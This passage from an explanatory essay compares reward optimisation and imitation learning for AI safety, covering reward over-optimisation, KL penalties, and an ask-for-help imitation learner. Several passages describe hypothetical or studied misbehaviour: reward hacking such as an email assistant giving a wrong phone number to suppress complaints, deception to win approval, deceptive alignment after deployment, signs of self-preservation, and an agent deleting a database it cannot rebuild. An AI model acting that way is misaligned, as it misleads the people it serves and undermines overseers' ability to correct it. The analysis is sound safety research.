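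If d is the square root of that KL divergence, the gain in the gold score after reinforcement learning roughly follows

gain = d (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain rises quickly, levels off and then falls. It peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and is back to zero where log d = a/b, so d is then about 2.7 times its value at the peak. In terms of KL divergence, a policy that moves about 7.4 times as far as the best stopping point has lost everything it gained. Larger reward models had a higher and later peak.

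Although the gold model was trained on human preferences, these curves show only how a smaller model's score diverges from a larger model's. The human evidence comes from the Reddit summaries, where labellers also preferred those from a moderately optimised policy to those from a heavily optimised one.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists, though a well-chosen penalty can control it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the usual KL penalty, which ties the policy to a reference model, with a bonus for varied output. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters then over-optimised severely, even with strict limits on the size of each update, whereas training with the KL penalty stayed stable. The safe distance from the starting point also varied between models, so a developer can't reuse one limit for all of them. The 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter versions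 moved steadily away from their starting points without immediately collapsing, while the 2.8-billion version over-optimised at similar distances.

Better reward models can also delay the decline. *APLOT* (2025) tested a new way of training them. Qwen2.5 models wrote several responses to each of 300 unfamiliar prompts, and a reward model trained the new way selected the response it scored highest. A larger gold model's scores for the selected responses kept rising with the number of candidates throughout the range tested. The decline may still appear with more candidates, and the judge was again a model.

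DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines when DPO and related methods move a policy far from its reference, sometimes during the first pass through the training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking any policy trained this way with new human judgements and adversarial prompts instead of trusting its score.

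Plain imitation learning has no learned reward for the model to exploit. Training for too long on too little data causes overfitting instead, but developers can detect this by measuring the loss on held-out demonstrations. To detect over-optimisation of a reward model, they need raters to judge the language model's current outputs, which costs more. These judgements won't reveal the problem if the raters share the reward model's errors.

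## Arguments about the safety of imitation and of reward optimisation

Raters can catch a model exploiting its reward only if they can tell that its answers are bad, which gets harder as models become more capable. Some researchers therefore argue that imitation is safer in principle, because a learner that only copies people has no score to exploit. Critics reply that such a learner will be too weak to be useful, or will differ from people in dangerous ways. Much of this debate concerns systems more capable than those tested so far, so it relies more on reasoning than on measurement.

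### A learner with no score to exploit

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main attraction is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do, so she can be confident that it won't devise an elaborate plan to seize power unless she would do so in its place.

A reward doesn't limit a model's behaviour in this way. Suppose a firm rewards its email assistant when customers don't complain. A model that imitated the annotator would apologise to Mr Dunn, as she would. A model trained on the reward might learn to give him a wrong phone number, so that his complaint never arrives.

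Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, extend the argument to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. A learner that did both would be imitating people very poorly, and an advanced imitation learner should do it well. They conclude that anyone who predicts that such a learner would cause extinction needs to justify every step of the argument for that prediction.

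Their claim concerns only extinction, so an accurate copy of a fraudster would count as safe. It also covers only models trained purely to imitate, but developers usually train chat assistants further with rewards.

The *compendium of problems with rlhf* quotes the common objection that RLHF does "whatever it has learned makes you hit the 'approve' button", even if that requires deception. Steiner, the quoted writer, extends the objection to debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a human judge. This argument is about incentives, so its strength depends on how often judges can recognise a false claim. The compendium also lists signs of self-preservation in larger RLHF models, but a model's statements about being shut down are weak evidence of how it would act.

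### Whether the KL penalty is enough

RLHF already gets some of imitation's safety from the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a model trained by imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty constrains the policy less than it appears to. An imitator can't fully predict what a person would do in a new situation, so it assigns some probability to actions the person would never take. This does little harm when the imitator acts alone, because it rarely takes those actions, but reinforcement learning can make them common.

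Suppose the annotator would never threaten a customer, but the imitator gives a threatening email a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always sends the threat has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitator. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the threat's reward only has to be about 0.7 points higher than that of other emails to outweigh the penalty. The penalty doesn't measure the policy's divergence from the annotator, which is infinite.

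More data may not solve the problem. For every hypothesis about how the annotator behaves, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximising the reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, an ideal Bayesian imitator gives the altered hypotheses about a millionth of the weight of the originals. A policy that acts on the altered hypotheses has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it runs. Developers of self-driving cars have found that unprecedented events keep occurring despite enormous datasets.

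Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument by training a language model with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty towards the Mixtral-8x7B base model. The base model still assigned some probability to simple behaviours, and the trained policy exploited this. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The theorem proves only that a harmful policy can stay within the KL limit, not that ordinary training would find one.

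### Supervising steps as well as results

Scheurer and colleagues, who developed ILF, argue that corrections have another safety advantage. A reward for the final result does not show which actions led to it, so the model may learn actions that nobody wanted. A person who comments on the work can say which part to change and why. In a long programming task, for example, they could comment each time the model writes and runs code.

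ILF gives the model a specific text to copy in each training update, instead of reinforcing whatever scored well. But in the main experiments, people commented only on finished summaries and programs, so those experiments don't show the benefit of supervising each step of a task. SCoRe comes closer to showing this because its expert corrects individual steps, although that expert is a model.

ILF also uses a score to select what the learner copies. A language model chooses the best of five revisions, or unit tests identify a working program. If a model were trained only on its own outputs that pass a test, the update would on average match that of a simple reinforcement learning method with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. ILF's revisions come from a different model, so the match is inexact, but the learner can still pick up the scorer's mistakes.

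One round of selection is weak optimisation, since choosing the best of five samples gives a KL divergence of at most about 0.8. But the optimisation can build up over several rounds. If the learner wrote the candidates itself and copied the winners perfectly, two rounds would be equivalent to choosing the best of 25 samples, and three rounds to choosing the best of 125, which gives a divergence of about 3.8. If the scorer wrongly favoured long summaries, the summaries would get longer in each round.

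ILF guards against this because people comment on new drafts in every round and can complain that the summaries are too long. A developer could also drop the selection step. In the experiment on Reddit summaries, that would have lowered the revisions' win rate against the original drafts by only about 5 percentage points.

Supervising steps doesn't help if people can't tell a good step from a bad one. Scheurer and colleagues acknowledge that ILF shares this problem with RLHF. The problem may be worse for steps than for results, because an unusual step in a good plan can look like a mistake to someone who hasn't thought of the plan.

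### Tasks that people can't demonstrate

A learner that only copies people is limited by what people can demonstrate. Christiano notes that robotic control systems already perform tasks that a person operating the robot by hand would find very difficult, and he expects the gap between these systems and human operators to grow.

In reply, he proposes imitating a person who has help from an AI system. One system might handle a robot's basic movements while a person decides how to combine them, and a second system would learn from her decisions. The annotator could write better emails with a model that drafts them and searches the order system. Another model could learn to produce emails of that quality by itself, and she could then use it as her next assistant. In principle, repeating this would keep improving the demonstrations without a reward.

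Assistance also brings back some of the risks that imitation was supposed to avoid. Any mistakes by the assistant that the annotator can't detect become part of her demonstrations. If the developer trained the assistant to win approval, it may have learned to persuade her. Assistance also weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument, because the fact that nobody has ever taken control of humanity shows little about what people with extremely capable assistants would do.

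A researcher can also study an unfamiliar problem for months and develop skills she has never demonstrated, which a fixed copy of her past work can't do. A developer could add a separate system that keeps learning towards some other objective, but the result would not be a pure imitator, so the argument for its safety would no longer apply. The model could instead imitate her learning by continuing to predict what she would do after months of study, but that would probably require better learning algorithms than today's.

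### When the copy can't do what the person does

Christiano's main objection is that a machine may be unable to match a person even if it is better than her in other ways. Suppose a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds 95% of the time and drops them the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them exactly as she does.

Suppose a person stacking blocks drops them 5% of the time and never takes as long as 10 seconds. One robot always drops the blocks, and another always stacks them but takes 10 seconds. The first robot behaves as the person does 5% of the time, and the second never does. The reverse KL divergence, which averages over the robot's own behaviour, is about 3 for the first robot and infinite for the second. The first robot is therefore the better imitator by both measures, even though it is useless.

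Behaviour cloning minimises the forward KL divergence instead, but has a related problem. It would probably train the robot to attempt the person's fast movements, which the robot can't complete. On longer tasks, an imperfect copy might begin a plan that it can't finish. Suppose a programmer restores a database by deleting it and then rebuilding it from a backup. An agent that has learned to delete the database but not to rebuild it would do more damage than one that has learned neither.

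Corrections partly address this problem. Someone watching the robot can tell it to work more slowly than she would herself. She could also provide the original demonstrations by operating the robot remotely, which would limit them to the robot's speed. Neither approach helps much if the learner is weak at reasoning, because the annotator may not know which plans it can finish.

Christiano thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximising a score. Developers could infer the person's goal from her behaviour and optimise for it, or have raters score how well the learner's actions reproduce what she meant to do. The robot would then learn to stack the blocks slowly, but it could also exploit the score, so he still thinks direct imitation is worth trying to fix.

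### Copying a person who plans

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that a model could plan further ahead than the person it imitates. People's decisions involve planning, so a flexible model that predicts them well will probably learn to plan too, though probably not in exactly the same way. A person thinks only so far ahead and wants only so much of anything. The model might learn to plan without those limits, which could give it a reason to acquire resources or resist being switched off.

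Krueger is unsure how serious this is. Small mistakes in the copy may be harmless, and developers could choose a type of model less likely to learn to plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish human planning from planning without limits. The annotator's emails suggest that there are things she wouldn't do to get Mr Dunn his boiler part. A model that treated her as planning without limits would predict her emails badly, and training would correct it. A model might in principle plan like her in most situations and without limits in a few, but this would be a more complicated explanation of the data.

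Their reply is convincing for situations similar to the training data. For new situations, it must be reconciled with the 2024 paper, which Cohen and Hutter also co-wrote. That paper argues that a good imitator can't rule out simple behaviours it has never seen. The two positions are compatible if the imitator gives unlimited planning a tiny probability and reinforcement learning would make it likely. But safety then depends on how small that probability is. If it is one in a million and a million copies each meet one such situation, the expected number of failures is about one.

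A further worry is deceptive alignment, in which a planner inside the network imitates people during training only to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that imitation learning would produce such a planner. First, the planner could do its job without information about anything beyond the current prediction, so little would lead it to plan for deployment. Second, another part of the network would have to predict what the person does, and the planner would only approve that prediction, so training should replace it with something simpler or more useful. These arguments concern what training would tend to favour, and they do not prove that a deceptive planner could not arise.

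Another argument concerns a model that continues a story about an AI that takes over the world. The model would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story wouldn't contain a working plan. This argument is less reassuring about smaller crimes, which human authors know how to describe.

Even a model that imitates a person perfectly will copy her faults. If she lies to customers to avoid arguments, the model will too, and a firm may run thousands of copies of it at once. The experiments on insecure code suggest that bad demonstrations can also affect behaviour well beyond the task demonstrated. Developers can choose their demonstrators carefully and check their work, but they can't observe how an honest employee would behave with powers she has never had.

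### A learner that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that requests help from the demonstrator when it can't predict what she would do. It starts with a weighted list of hypotheses about her and updates the weights each time it observes her act. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all more probable ones.

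For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and takes the action with that probability. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask for help. Suppose it has three plausible hypotheses about how the annotator would answer Mr Dunn:

| Hypothesis | Gives the date as 14 May | Says the date is unconfirmed | Offers a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
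| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Lowest probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The learner gives the date 10% of the time, says it is unconfirmed 20% of the time and asks the annotator the other 70%. If later evidence rules out C, it asks only 20% of the time. It never offers a refund by itself while B remains plausible.

If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the learner never chooses an action on its own more often than the annotator would. The annotator may also choose that action when the learner asks her, so its total probability can at most double at each step. Over ten steps, the probability of a disaster can grow by a factor of at most about 1,000 (2^10), so a disaster that she would cause once in a million runs has a chance of at most about 1 in 1,000.

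For longer runs, the guarantee depends on the learner asking less and less often. Let w be the initial weight of the true hypothesis, A the number of possible actions and θₜ the probability of asking at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ (A/α³)(24/w + 12)

The sum over all time is finite, so the probability of asking has to shrink towards zero, although the learner may never stop asking completely. The true hypothesis remains plausible throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, events that would be extremely unlikely with the annotator in charge remain unlikely with the learner in charge, provided the world responds in the same way to both. Unlike the earlier guarantees for imitation learning, this one doesn't require the learner to practise the same task repeatedly from the beginning, which matters because a firm can't restart its relationship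 with a customer.

With three actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true hypothesis has at least a 99% chance of remaining plausible. But the limit on the sum is about 7 × 10¹⁵, so the learner could ask for help at each of its first 7 quadrillion steps without exceeding it.

The learner did far better in a simulation in which a travel agent chose restaurants for three demanding clients. It had about half a million hypotheses about her choices. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. About three-eighths of the steps included a request from a client, so it needed help with roughly 4% of requests. However, the true hypothesis was among its hypotheses from the start.

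Cohen and colleagues call this assumption a main weakness of their results and say it is often unrealistic. The stronger guarantees for behaviour cloning rely on the same realizability assumption. No model of the annotator will be exactly right. The developer also has to set α well below w without knowing w.

The method in its ideal form also requires too much computation to run, because the learner has to consult every plausible hypothesis at every step. In the discussion of michaelcohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Christiano pointed out that efficient methods, such as training a neural network, probably run only one hypothesis most of the time. He also thought harmful hypotheses might have 2¹⁰⁰ or more times the weight of the true one. A related algorithm suggested in the discussion would need an amount of computation proportional to that ratio.

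Cohen expected the ratio to be much smaller. A deceptive hypothesis has to compute both what the person would do and when to deviate, so he thought the honest part alone should be simpler. Christiano replied that part of a program can be more complicated than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. He also asked whether it is always safe for a learner to stop and wait. A car that asks for help during an emergency manoeuvre may crash before the answer arrives.

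Developers can approximate the method by training several networks and asking for help when they disagree, much as HG-DAgger uses disagreement to estimate risk. The approximation loses the guarantee, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues propose using the ideal learner as the reference for the KL penalty. An action the annotator would never take would then have zero probability and incur an infinite penalty. They couldn't test this because the ideal learner is intractable.

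*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a newer guarantee for an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure how similar they are. The agent can then ask for help whenever a situation is unlike any it has seen. Over time, its average performance approaches the mentor's and it asks less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. Without outside help or some other assumption, no such guarantee is possible, because the agent can't tell whether an untried action would be wonderful or disastrous.

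However, the agent may need an enormous amount of experience. Their limit on its total shortfall grows with the number of steps raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions used to describe a situation. Halving the limit on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps if n is 1, and about 4 million times as many if n is 10. Describing a customer's email would probably take far more than ten dimensions.
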